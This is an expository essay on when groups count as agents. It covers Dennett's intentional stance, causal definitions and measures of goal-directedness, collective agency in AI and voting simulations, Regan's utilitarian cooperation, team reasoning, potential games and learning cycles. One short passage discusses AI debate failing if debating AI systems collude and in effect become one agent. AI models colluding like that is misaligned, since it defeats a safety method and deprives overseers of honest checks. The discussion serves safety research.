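List and Pettit's conditions concern how a group works internally. Another view considers only whether treating the group as an agent helps predict what it will do. On this view, if assuming that a country wants cheap energy helps predict its actions, the country is an agent with that goal, however it makes its decisions. A school of fish avoiding a predator could therefore qualify, even though it has no procedure for deciding anything. A committee with a detailed constitution could fail to qualify if no goal makes its decisions easier to predict.

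### The intentional stance

The view comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, we work from its physical state and the laws of physics. In the design stance, we assume it will do what its makers built it to do, as people do when they set an alarm clock without knowing what is inside. In the intentional stance, we treat it as if it had beliefs and desires and acted rationally on them, as people routinely do with each other. *Dennett's Ark*, a review of his work in the London Review of Books, says that he sometimes extends this stance even to a thermostat, which we can treat as wanting the room warm and believing that it is cold.

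Dennett's position in *True Believers* draws on two opinions about what makes it true that someone has a belief. On the first, having a belief is like having a virus, an internal fact that observers can only guess at, while on the second it is more like having style or talent, which depends partly on how others interpret a person. He imagines a Martian who can predict human behaviour only by calculating the movements of particles. An Earthling overhears a woman on the phone asking her husband to bring home some wine, and predicts that he will arrive with a bottle. The Martian eventually gets the same answer, but can't see how the Earthling got there so easily. In a passage that Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes, Dennett says that there really are patterns in human affairs that survive all sorts of physical disturbance, and that we describe them in terms of beliefs and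 desires.

Treating a group as an agent can help predict what it does. For example, a country may pursue the same foreign policy through several changes of minister, so someone who knows the policy can predict much of what the country does abroad without knowing who is in office. But this test is loose, because some utility function fits even a rock's behavior. To make the view usable, its proponents have to say what kind of prediction counts.

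### Systems that would adapt

Suppose a rock is exactly the right size to block a pipe. Its behaviour is ideal for stopping the water, which is a simple goal, so a rule that allows only simple utility functions would not rule it out as an agent. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, do rule it out. Roughly, they count something as an agent if it would change its policy (its rule for what to do given what it observes) if its actions had different effects. The rock would not grow to fit a wider pipe, but a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

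Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3. Suppose someone starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse can learn this over many trials. If it switches to choosing left, it has adapted. It should also switch if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice gets so bad that the mouse usually slips, because choosing left would then usually take it right.

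Experiments like this can also show what the mouse wants. If the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, a mouse that cares only about cheese will stop responding to changes in the ice, because its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese.

A thermostat is harder to classify. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is. They say the same about most AI systems trained by trial and error, whose policies are fixed once training ends. By the same reasoning, an office that follows an obsolete rulebook may not be an agent, but the office together with the managers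 who would rewrite it may be.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts

This method requires specifying which variables describe how the world works, such as how slippery the ice is, and which describe what happens on one occasion, such as where the mouse goes. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that Kenton and colleagues leave this distinction undefined. Essentially the same causal model can be written with or without variables of the first kind, and the method identifies an agent only in the version that has them. MacDermott and colleagues also think goal-directedness is a matter of degree, which fits Dennett's view better than a yes-or-no answer does.

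Their measure scores how well a goal predicts behaviour. Take a mouse that can see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Let getting the cheese be worth 1 and missing it −1. The measure compares the mouse with imaginary choosers who have this goal and pursue it with different degrees of competence. Each one picks an option worth *U* with a probability proportional to e^(*βU*), where *β* is its competence. If *β* is 0, it chooses at random. If *β* is very large, it almost always picks the best option. If *β* is ln 2, the two options have weights of 2 and ½, so it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, which matches the mouse. The score is how much better this chooser predicts the mouse than a coin toss would:

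0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19.

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest score possible with two options. A mouse that always runs away from it scores the same, because the goal of avoiding cheese predicts its behaviour perfectly.

Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that an agent is pursuing it, because more policies do well at it. MacDermott and colleagues tested agents that move around a grid with a cliff along one side. As they lengthened the goal region from one square to four, the score of an agent that pursued the goal perfectly fell from 37.8 to 18.9. When they instead searched for the goal that best predicted the agent's behavior, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always headed for the nearest part of the region, a narrower goal than reaching any part of it.

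The measure can be applied to Angelica and Tommy as a single chooser whose options are the four profiles, which makes the maximum score ln 4, or about 1.39. If the pair's goal can depend only on the payoffs, the best goal ranks 1, 1 highest, but it gives both children sleeping the same probability as both being awake. It therefore gives what they actually do a probability of one half, and the pair scores 0.69. The two prisoners get the same score if half their games are the original dilemma and half are the version with the lopsided outcomes swapped, because a fixed goal can at best treat their two results as equally good. A single chooser who maximised the total payoff would score the full 1.39 in these games. A goal about payoffs therefore predicts something about each pair, but much less than it would if the pair were one maximiser.

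The cousins can also get the full 1.39 if the goal is allowed to depend on who is asleep. MacDermott and colleagues themselves warn that anything that behaves in a fixed way gets the highest possible score for the goal of behaving that way, so measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text would tell us little. Conversely, a system's score will be misleadingly low if the observer never thinks to measure the goal it is pursuing. They suggest that looking at how a neural network works inside might eventually help. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines probes of a model's internal representations with tests of its behaviour, including tests in which the environment changes or the agent faces several goals.

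### Replacing several agents with one

These methods were made for individuals. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, adapt the idea to groups, partly because they worry that several simple AI systems might together form an agent with goals that none of them has. They ask when a model with one agent can replace a model with several. The procedure has four steps:

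1. Write a causal model of the members. It includes what happens on a given occasion, such as each member's action and its result. It also includes the mechanisms behind these, such as each member's policy and the chance that an action has a certain result.
2. Write a simpler model in which one agent stands in for some or all of the members.
3. Say how the models correspond. This means specifying which parts of the first model each part of the second represents, and how to translate results and interventions. An intervention is a change from outside, such as a new tax.
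4. Check that they agree. Intervene in the detailed model, work out what the members do, and translate the result. Then translate the intervention, make it in the simple model, and work out what the single agent does. The answers must match.

If *τ* translates results and *ω* translates interventions, the requirement for every intervention *y* that has a translation is

*τ*(result of *y* in the detailed model) = result of *ω*(*y*) in the simple model.

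The two models must also match when nobody intervenes. If the members' game has several equilibria, the simple model must have a matching solution for each one, with the same probabilities.

The simple model must still contain an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues say that something is an agent with a given utility function if, in every circumstance the model allows, its policy is a best response to the other mechanisms, meaning that no other policy would give it higher expected utility. They also allow other standards of rationality, but this is the main one. A rock meets this standard if its utility function gives every outcome the same value, because then every policy is a best response. To exclude such cases, they call an agent non-trivial only if its policy differs between at least two circumstances.

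This standard is demanding for a group. A group that meets it maximises a utility function, so it has a single ranking of whatever that function depends on.

### The actor and the critic

In one common design for AI systems that learn from rewards, an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts how much reward each will bring. The actor's goal is to choose the action with the highest predicted reward, while the critic's goal is to predict accurately, whether the reward is high or low. So neither maximises reward, but the system as a whole seems to.

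In a numerical example, the actor can press a left or a right button, and then a light turns green or red. The left button gives green 30 per cent of the time, and the right button 60 per cent. A reward follows green 90 per cent of the time and red 20 per cent of the time.

| | Chance of reward, left button | Chance of reward, right button | Actor presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Green usually pays** | 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41 | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62 | Right |
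| **Red usually pays** | 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.69 | 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.48 | Left |

In the second row, someone has swapped the rewards for green and red. The critic learns the new chances and changes its predictions, so the actor switches to the left button. If the critic's predictions had not changed, the actor would have kept pressing the right one. A single agent that maximised reward would also press right in the first row and left in the second. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two models agree whatever the chances of green and of reward, so the one-agent model is a valid replacement.

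This solves a puzzle about predicting what such systems will try to influence. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that one could reasonably draw the system with the critic as its only agent. A standard analysis of that diagram implies that the system is not trying to influence the light or the reward, which is clearly wrong. Kenton and colleagues found two agents in the system. They said that a coarser diagram with a single agent was also accurate but gave no argument for this, and Jørgensen and colleagues supply one.

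Their result depends on the critic being right about both buttons, and the critic's own goal doesn't ensure this. Suppose green usually yields a reward, and the critic correctly predicts 0.41 for the left button but wrongly predicts 0.1 for the right. The actor presses left. The critic can't do better by correcting its mistake about the right button, because nobody presses it. Neither can gain by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium, although the system gets 0.41 when it could get 0.62. Jørgensen and colleagues avoid this by specifying that the critic predicts both rewards correctly. In practice, something else would have to ensure this, such as an actor that occasionally tries the other button.

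### Two agents who want the same thing

One might expect a group to count as one agent if its members all have the same utility function. Jørgensen and colleagues show that this isn't enough. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both get the same payoff:

| | Second chooses 0 | Second chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **First chooses 0** | 1 | 0 |
| **First chooses 1** | 0 | 2 |

A single agent in charge of both choices would choose 1 twice and get 2. Two separate agents might do the same, but both choosing 0 is also an equilibrium, because either would get nothing by switching alone. The one-agent model can't replace the members' model, because it has one solution and the members' model has two. The three judges who all prefer A fail in much the same way when they unanimously elect B. On this point the predictive view agrees with Nardo that maximisers do not necessarily form a maximiser, even if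 they have no conflict.

The pair does form one agent if each member assumes the other will adapt to its choice, since each will then choose 1. So the answer depends on how the members reason as well as on what they want. Kenton and colleagues' method gives a different answer in a related case, assigning all the decisions of a human and a robot who share a utility function to one agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as a mistake and attribute it to an assumption that doesn't hold in such cases.

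### Parts that never adapt

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that some groups can be agents only in the trivial sense, like the rock. Suppose that each member follows a fixed policy, one that would stay the same however the others' policies or the rest of the world changed. Then, under two technical conditions, anything that represents these members in the simpler model also has a fixed policy. For example, a group of thermostats that never adapt will not adapt either, however many thermostats it contains.

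One condition is that every possible change in the simple model must correspond to some change in the detailed one. The other is that the simple model must not merge things that the members can tell apart. For example, an awning might open in rain and stay shut in snow. If the model records only whether the weather is wet, the awning will usually open in wet weather in summer and usually stay shut in wet weather in winter. It will seem to have adapted to the season, although its policy has not changed.

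Jørgensen and colleagues hope that results like this could help with AI debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other. The method could fail if the debaters colluded and in effect became one agent. The proposition could apply to debaters whose policies no longer change, but not to the training process that shaped those policies, because training responds to its surroundings. It also doesn't establish whether members who adapt will form an agent, and the members in all of Nardo's examples adapt.

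### Countries as agents

Jørgensen and colleagues test their approach in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²,

where *q* is the country's own pollution and *Q* is the world total. The numbers *a*, *b* and *d* differ from citizen to citizen. Pollution at home brings benefits, such as cheap energy, that eventually tail off, while pollution anywhere does harm.

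They compare three voting rules. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their preferences, the country picks the level with the highest total utility, and payments make it worthwhile to report honestly. Under median voting, the country adopts the median of the levels its citizens vote for. Under the random dictator rule, a randomly chosen citizen decides for everyone.

The simple model replaces the citizens of each country with a single agent, whose utility function has the same form but uses the country's own numbers *A*, *B* and *D*. Setting the derivative with respect to *q* to zero gives the country's best response:

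*q* = *A*/2*B* − (*D*/*B*)*Q*.

A country therefore pollutes less when the rest of the world pollutes more, and *D*/*B* is how strongly it responds. The interventions reduce how much citizens value pollution (the number *a*), as a tax or a campaign might. To estimate *D*/*B* for a country, Jørgensen and colleagues intervene only on foreigners and see how the country reacts. They then train a neural network on 1,000 interventions to predict *A*/*B*, and test it on 500 new ones. For comparison, a baseline always predicts the pollution levels that would occur without any intervention. The mean absolute errors, added up over the five countries, were:

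| Voting rule | Baseline | One-agent model | Model's error against the baseline's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95% smaller |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 89% smaller |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9% larger |

The first result was certain to be good, because the sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as each citizen's utility, so a country that maximises the sum is exactly the kind of agent the model assumes. The remaining error of 0.062 comes from the estimation. The error of 0.142 for median voting is more interesting, because no similar argument guarantees a good result there. It makes sense that this error is small, since the median citizen also maximises a utility of the form the model assumes, although an intervention can change who the median citizen is.

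However, these low errors are weaker evidence of agency than they look. The network can use the preferences of all 1,000 citizens to predict each country's *A*/*B*. Once *D*/*B* is fixed, for any pollution levels there are values of *A*/*B* that produce them. The network could therefore learn to predict a country's pollution even if the country did not respond to its neighbours as an agent would, as long as its pollution depended on people's preferences in some regular way. A stricter test would let each country's *A*/*B* depend only on its own citizens' preferences, then check the predictions when preferences change abroad.

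The failure under random dictators does not show that these countries aren't agents, either. The model could have matched the baseline by ignoring the interventions and predicting the same levels every time. Since it did worse, the training must have gone wrong, probably because the network treated the effects of random draws as effects of the interventions. Jørgensen and colleagues say only that the result shows how hard it is to learn the translation for this rule. Even a perfectly trained model would have made large errors, because it had to predict a single level without knowing who would be in charge.

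Under this rule, the dictator who is drawn maximises a utility function of exactly the form the model assumes, so on any one occasion the country behaves just like an agent. But another dictator could choose a different level in the same circumstances. Over many draws, no fixed utility function accounts for what the country does unless it takes into account who was drawn. Such a function would redescribe the country's behaviour by listing the preferences of everyone who might be in charge.

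### Whether it depends on who is predicting

The obvious objection to this view is that it makes whether a group is an agent depend on who is predicting its behavior, and it shouldn't. Dennett's Martian, who can calculate where every particle will go, gains nothing by treating a country as an agent, while a diplomat may have no other practical way to predict what the country will do. Rajcic and Søgaard put this worry in the title of *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025).

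Jørgensen and colleagues' test does not depend on the observer in this way. Given the two models, the translation between them and a list of interventions, the Martian and the diplomat should reach the same verdict on whether the models agree. The Martian may have no use for the simple model but can still check that it is correct.

Someone still has to choose which variables to include in the models, and Kenton and colleagues accept that this choice affects what counts as a decision or a goal. For example, if a model of the mouse leaves out the cheese, the mouse will seem to want to be in the right-hand square for its own sake.

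The choice of interventions matters just as much. The one-agent model of the actor and critic handles any change to the lights or the rewards. It can't represent someone replacing the critic with one that overrates the worse button, because it doesn't include the critic. An experimenter who changes only rewards will find one agent that maximises reward, while an engineer who swaps critics will find two parts with different goals. Both are right about the changes they make. A government can reasonably treat a company as one agent when predicting its response to a tax, even if that would be a bad way to predict what happens after a boardroom coup.

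This is a problem for anyone who wants a single answer, such as someone who wants to hold a company responsible for what it did, because a company's guilt should not depend on which experiments a prosecutor has in mind. It is less of a problem for people who want to predict or control a group, since they usually know what changes they expect or could make.

People who hold this view do need to consider enough changes to the group's situation. In the original prisoner's dilemma, the two prisoners behave exactly like the spiteful official who chooses for both. After someone swaps the two outcomes in which only one prisoner defects, the official still has both defect, but the prisoners cooperate when they choose for themselves.

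## Whether the answer depends on how the agents reach a joint choice

The comparison between the prisoners and the spiteful official assumes that the prisoners play the equilibrium of each game, and Nardo's examples rest on the same assumption. Game theorists have long complained that Nash equilibrium allows results that sensible people would avoid. It also doesn't explain how players reach an equilibrium. Perhaps groups would turn out to choose by outcomes under a better account of how they reach a joint choice.

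### Equilibria that careful players avoid

The equilibrium in which three judges who all prefer A unanimously elect B is the easiest to object to. A judge never does worse by voting A and sometimes does better, so game theorists call voting B weakly dominated. The economist Reinhard Selten's idea that players occasionally make mistakes gives a reason to rule out such votes. Suppose that each of the other two judges means to vote B but votes A by accident with probability ε. Judge 1's vote then decides the outcome only if exactly one of them slips, which has probability 2ε(1 − ε), or about 2 per cent when ε is 1 per cent. Since her vote makes no difference otherwise, she should vote A. The same reasoning applies to the other judges, so the only equilibrium left is AAA, in which all three vote A.

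The stricter rule removes the unwanted result, but the panel still doesn't choose by outcomes. A also wins under AAB, yet the rule excludes AAB because judge 3's vote is pointless. The panel now accepts only one of the four ways of electing A.

A better repair is to let the judges sometimes switch to a vote they like equally well. From BBB, judge 3 can switch to A, since B wins anyway. Judge 2 then switches too, which makes A win. After that, no judge will make a change that lets B win, although they may keep moving between AAA and the profiles with one vote for B. The panel therefore ends up accepting every way of electing A and no way of electing B, as choosing by outcomes requires. So whether this panel pursues outcomes depends on how its judges reach their joint choice.

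None of this helps in the babysitting game. Rare mistakes do not change either child's reason to be awake, and neither child is ever indifferent between sleeping and waking, so neither drifts from one to the other. A trusted adult who advised each child privately could not get them both to sleep either, because Angelica would do better to ignore any advice to sleep.

### A shared goal is not enough

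The cousins want different things, so one might suspect that a failure as stubborn as theirs requires a conflict of interest. The following game shows that it doesn't. Two players each choose a, b or c, and both receive the payoff shown:

| | Second chooses a | Second chooses b | Second chooses c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First chooses a** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **First chooses b** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **First chooses c** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

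At (a, a) both players get 1, and a player who switches alone brings them both down to 0. At (b, b) both also get 1, but the second player can raise this to 2 by switching to c. So the pair accepts (a, a) and rejects (b, b), although both players get the same from each. It also accepts (b, c). The refinements that helped the judges have no effect here, because each player strictly loses by leaving (a, a).

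### Regan's two buttons

Moral philosophers met a version of this problem in asking what utilitarianism, the view that people should bring about the best consequences, requires of people who act together. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, imagines two agents, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button and cannot influence each other. The numbers measure how good the world will be:

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
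|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 0 | 6 |

Suppose both follow act-utilitarianism, which tells each person to do whatever has the best consequences in the circumstances. Both obey it if both push, but they also both obey it if neither pushes, since either one pushing alone would have turned 6 into 0. Regan concludes that when everyone obeys act-utilitarianism, the best result is always possible but not guaranteed. The joint choice rule allows the profiles worth 10 and 6 and excludes both profiles worth 0, so the pair chooses by outcomes in this game, though it may not choose the best one.

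The natural reaction is that both should obviously push. The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued similarly that rational people of goodwill who understood the situation, and knew this about each other, would act as if they had agreed on a plan. Regan grants that pushing is obviously right in some sense, but denies that act-utilitarianism makes it so, because the theory tells Whiff not to push if Poof, for any reason, does not.

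Being in identical positions also doesn't mean that Whiff and Poof ought to do the same thing. Regan changes the numbers so that both pushing is worth 3, one pushing alone is worth 4, and neither pushing is worth 0. If they make the same choice, they get at most 3, but two act-utilitarians who both obey their theory choose differently and get 4.

Others have suggested counting each person's share of a joint result instead of the difference that person makes. Regan shows that this can lead to a much worse outcome. Suppose that a benefit worth 50 requires at least 60 people, 59 are already taking part, and Jones could produce a separate benefit worth 1 by staying out. His share of the joint benefit would be 50/60, which is less than 1, so if he counts shares he stays out, and 50 is lost to gain 1.

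### Why no rule about acts will do

Regan's main result is that no improved theory of the same kind can solve the problem. He wants a theory with two properties. Anyone who follows it should produce the best consequences they can in their circumstances, and if everyone follows it, they should together produce the best consequences possible. He proves that no theory can have both if following it depends only on which of the available acts a person does:

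1. Suppose Poof does not push. By the first property, Whiff can follow the theory only by not pushing. The theory must permit him to do something, so it permits this.
2. By the same argument, the theory permits Poof not to push when Whiff does not.
3. If neither pushes, then, both have followed the theory, and the result is worth 6 when it could have been 10. The theory lacks the second property.

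A theory that specifies which acts are permissible for each person, given what the others do, is very close to a choice rule, so Regan's proof also applies to Nardo's framework. The joint choice rule must accept 6 here unless some member's rule sometimes accepts nothing or accepts an option that is not the best in that member's context.

The theory could avoid this problem by requiring that if the other person doesn't push, you must not push either, and must also hold your finger further from your button than he holds his. If neither person pushes, they cannot both obey this rule, because each would have to hold his finger further away than the other. So if both obey, both push. Regan sets such theories aside as gimmicks.

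His own solution, co-operative utilitarianism, also requires more than an act. Each person first identifies the others who are willing and able to cooperate, and then does their part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone else behaves. If Whiff and Poof are both cooperators, they both push. If Whiff finds that Poof is not a cooperator and will not push, he doesn't push either, which secures the 6. Under a simpler theory, on which everyone should play their part in the best overall plan regardless of what others do, he would push alone and get 0.

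Regan admits a defect in the theory, since it does not count the consequences that going through this procedure may itself have. For instance, the agents could take so long to identify cooperators that they miss the chance to push. But where the procedure works and everybody cooperates, the group chooses the best result available, as a single agent with their shared goal would.

### Reasoning as a team

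Economists use the name Hi-Lo for a game like Regan's, with a high and a low way to match. If Whiff thinks that Poof will push with probability *q*, pushing is worth 10*q* to him and not pushing is worth 6(1 − *q*), so he should push if *q* is more than 0.375. But what Poof will do depends on what Poof expects of Whiff, which depends on what Whiff expects of Poof, and so on without end. The theory of best replies therefore gives neither of them a reason to prefer the high match, though hardly anyone doubts that they should choose it.

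The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden proposed that people in such games ask "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do?". On this account, called team reasoning, each person finds the profile that is best for the team, then does their part in it. Whiff can work out the plan without first predicting Poof's choice, so the regress never starts.

He does need to know that Poof is reasoning in the same way. Sugden emphasises that members need some assurance about one another, and Bacharach worked out what a team should do when some of its members may not think as a team. Suppose Whiff and Poof each do so with probability *p*, and otherwise do not push. If those who think as a team plan to push, the average result is

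10*p*² + 6(1 − *p*)²,

because a mismatch is worth nothing. If they plan not to push, the result is always 6. The plan to push is better only when *p* is above three quarters. At even odds it would be worth 4, so a sensible team would settle for the low match.

One objection is that people could find the high match without any of this. If Whiff expects Poof to choose at random, he gets 5 on average by pushing and 3 by not pushing, so he pushes. Anyone who expects Whiff to reason this way will push too. This explanation is simpler, but it starts from the belief that somebody chooses at random, which both of them can see is false. Experiments in which people must match their choices may help distinguish the two explanations.

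The more important objection for groups is that team reasoning assumes what it was supposed to explain. If each member already asks what would be best for the group, then of course the group pursues what is best for it. This doesn't matter much for Whiff and Poof, who start with a common goal, but Angelica and Tommy don't have one. If their team's goal is the total payoff, three of their four profiles are equally good, including the one in which Angelica takes both cookies, and Tommy might reasonably question how that became the team's goal.

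Team reasoners are also not the kind of members Nardo's claim is about. When Poof does not push, Whiff's context is that pushing leads to 0 and not pushing leads to 6. That context would be the same if both pushing led to 3 instead of 10, but then a team reasoner would have no reason to push. What Whiff does therefore depends on the whole game, so a choice rule can't describe it, because it responds only to his context. Bacharach and Sugden could fairly reply that this is a limitation of choice rules. Even so, their account shows how individuals might turn themselves into an agent, and individuals who don't do so can still fail to be one.

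### Members who know they will choose alike

*Game Theory without Argmax* also sketches a change to the joint choice rule that keeps each member's own goal. In the ordinary rule, a member considers changing their choice while everyone else's stays the same. But if two players are exact copies, one's choice is strong evidence of what the other will choose. *Game Theory without Argmax [Part 2]* therefore tentatively suggests that, for some decision theories, when a player considers a choice x, the context should give the outcome of both players choosing x. In the prisoner's dilemma, each copy then compares 3 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, so both cooperate.

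This change removes Nardo's counterexample in the babysitting game. Each child now compares both sleeping with both waking, and gets 1 either way. If we then discard the profiles in which they choose differently, as Nardo suggests, the pair accepts the two that remain, both asleep and both awake. The ordinary rule treated these two profiles differently because each came with its own alternatives, whereas copies always have the same alternatives.

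However, players who can only choose alike miss any outcome that requires different choices. In the game with options a, b and c, copies would accept (a, a) and (b, b), which are worth 1, and never consider (b, c), which is worth 2. The assumption also fits the cousins poorly, since Angelica wants to wake precisely because she thinks Tommy might stay asleep.

### As-if goals

Even if nobody reasons as a team, a group can behave as though it were trying to increase some quantity. Such a quantity, or as-if goal, rises whenever one player makes a move that benefits them. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley studied these quantities in 1996 and called them potentials. In the simplest kind, any one player's move changes the potential by exactly as much as it changes that player's payoff.

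The prisoner's dilemma has one:

| Profile | Payoffs | Total payoff | As-if goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 | 0 |
| One defects | 5, 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 2 | 3 |

The first player to defect raises their payoff from 3 to 5, so the quantity rises by 2. The second raises theirs from 0 to 1, so the quantity rises by 1. An observer could predict the prisoners' choices perfectly by supposing that they want to maximise this quantity, though neither cares about it and their total payoff falls as it rises.

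The as-if goal is a property of the game rather than of the pair playing it. In the version with the lopsided outcomes swapped, a player gains 4 by being the first to cooperate and 3 by being the second, so the as-if goal is 0 when both defect, 4 when one cooperates alone and 7 when both cooperate. Mutual cooperation now ranks highest among the same four outcomes, whereas mutual defection ranked highest before.

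Babysitting has no quantity that matches the payoff changes exactly, but one can still put its profiles in order. If only Tommy is awake, he gains by going to sleep, which leaves both asleep. Angelica then gains by waking, and Tommy gains by waking in turn. An as-if goal must rise at each of these steps, so it has to put the profiles in this order, lowest first:

1. Only Tommy awake, for 0, 0
2. Both asleep, for 1, 1
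3. Only Angelica awake, for 2, 0
4. Both awake, for 1, 1

So the cousins do have an as-if goal, and if they move one at a time, they will reach its highest-ranked outcome from any starting point. But both being awake ranks two places above both being asleep, even though each child gets the same payoff in either case. The pair's apparent goal therefore cannot be a function of the children's payoffs alone.

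In matching pennies, the improving moves form a cycle. If both pennies show heads, player 2 gains by switching to tails. Player 1 then gains by switching to tails, player 2 by switching back to heads, and player 1 by switching back to heads, which returns both pennies to where they started. No quantity can rise at every step and still return to its starting value, so this game has no as-if goal.

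### Splitting a game into its parts

Most games are somewhere between these cases. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) proves that any finite game splits into a part with an as-if goal, a part that cycles, and a part that makes no difference to what anybody should do. The paper represents a game as a network, with a point for each profile and a line between any two profiles that differ by one player's choice. It labels each line with how much that player would gain by switching. Matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors consist entirely of the cyclic part. Such games almost never have an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, while games with an as-if goal always have one.

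For a game with two players and two options each, one can do the split by hand. Go once round the four profiles, add up the gains, and divide by four. The answer is the cycling part of each move, and whatever is left over comes from the as-if goal. For the cousins, starting with both asleep:

| Move | Mover's gain | As-if part | Cycling part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angelica wakes | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tommy wakes | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
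| Angelica goes to sleep | −1 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Tommy goes to sleep | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The gains add up to 2, so the cycling part is 0.5 for every move. In the as-if part alone, both awake is still 1 higher than both asleep, so the cycling part is not what makes the cousins fail. It would disappear if Angelica got −2 instead of 0 from trouble, because she would then lose 3 by going to sleep and the gains would add up to zero, leaving only the as-if goal. The pair would still accept one of the two profiles worth 1, 1 and reject the other.

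*Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) uses this split to score how close a game is to having an as-if goal, with zero for games that are entirely cyclic, and uses the score to study when learning settles down. A high score does not show whether the group chooses by outcomes, because the score leaves out the remaining part of the split.

Candogan and colleagues call this part nonstrategic. It consists of payoffs that a player receives because of what others do, whatever the player does. Adding such payoffs leaves every equilibrium where it was, because it changes nobody's gain from moving. But it can make the equilibrium as good or as bad as one likes. Suppose each prisoner receives a bonus whenever the other defects:

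| Bonus | Both cooperate | One defects (defector, cooperator) | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 | 3, 3 |
| 4 | 3, 3 | 5, 4 | 5, 5 |

In every row, a player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector, so both defect. Neither wants this result when there is no bonus, but it is the best result for both when the bonus is 4.

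With a bonus of 2, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a counterexample of Nardo's kind. The pair accepts mutual defection and rejects mutual cooperation, although each player gets 3 either way. The same method works for any two-player game in which the pair accepts one profile and rejects another that changes both players' choices. It is enough to add to each player's payoff an amount that depends only on the other's choice, set so that the player gets the same payoff in both profiles.

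The equal payoffs need not be a coincidence, because they are easy to arrange without changing what anyone has reason to do. Even a group with a perfect as-if goal can therefore fail to choose by outcomes.

### Learning that never settles

Shapley showed in 1964 that players who keep adjusting their choices may never reach a Nash equilibrium, although people often defend the concept by saying that such players eventually will. His players use fictitious play, meaning each always chooses the best reply to the other's past choices. His game can be written as rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1 and a loss or tie scores 0.

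Suppose Row shows rock and Column shows paper. Row switches to scissors and wins, then Column switches to rock and wins, then Row switches to paper, and so on through the six profiles in which somebody wins. The only equilibrium has both players choosing at random with equal chances, but fictitious play spirals away from it towards this cycle. The players do better on the cycle, where somebody always wins and their payoffs add up to 1, than at the equilibrium, where they tie a third of the time and the total averages two thirds.

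Players also cycle in matching pennies, but there the share of time they spend on each side settles at the equilibrium's one half. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, explain that cycles of four profiles are special in this way. They give an efficient test for whether a cycle is stable, meaning that play starting slightly off the cycle still follows it. The test gives the same answer for best-reply learning and for the replicator dynamic, in which options that do better than average become more common. They also prove that a cycle is stable if no player can gain by leaving it. In one family of three-player games, payoffs on such a cycle can exceed equilibrium payoffs by an arbitrarily large factor.

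*Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) reports a known result that no uncoupled learning method reaches an equilibrium in every game from every starting point. A method is uncoupled if each player adjusts without knowing the others' payoffs, which is the usual situation. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) goes further and proves that in some games any dynamics, coupled or not, will fail to converge to the equilibria.

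*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) points out two limits of that result. The proof uses a game with a rare numerical coincidence in its payoffs, and it relies on a very strict definition of convergence. Without these, a trivial method works, in which the players pick an equilibrium and move straight towards it. But they would have to find the equilibrium first. Computing even one step of this method is as hard as finding an equilibrium, which computer scientists believe nobody can do efficiently in general. Biggar and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the same is true of every method guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and they give reasons to think that the usual kinds of proof will fail.

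Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, find a different obstacle in games where players adjust continuous quantities. In one game, each player sets three quantities and one player's gain is the other's loss. The points where neither player can gain by a small adjustment form a closed loop and one isolated point. No learning rule can leave all these points fixed and steadily draw all other play towards them, because it would have to shrink the solid block of possible choices towards the loop and the separate point without tearing the block or moving any point on the loop. The obstacle remains if the payoffs change slightly, but it does not apply to rules that use randomness, make sudden jumps or aim for one chosen point.

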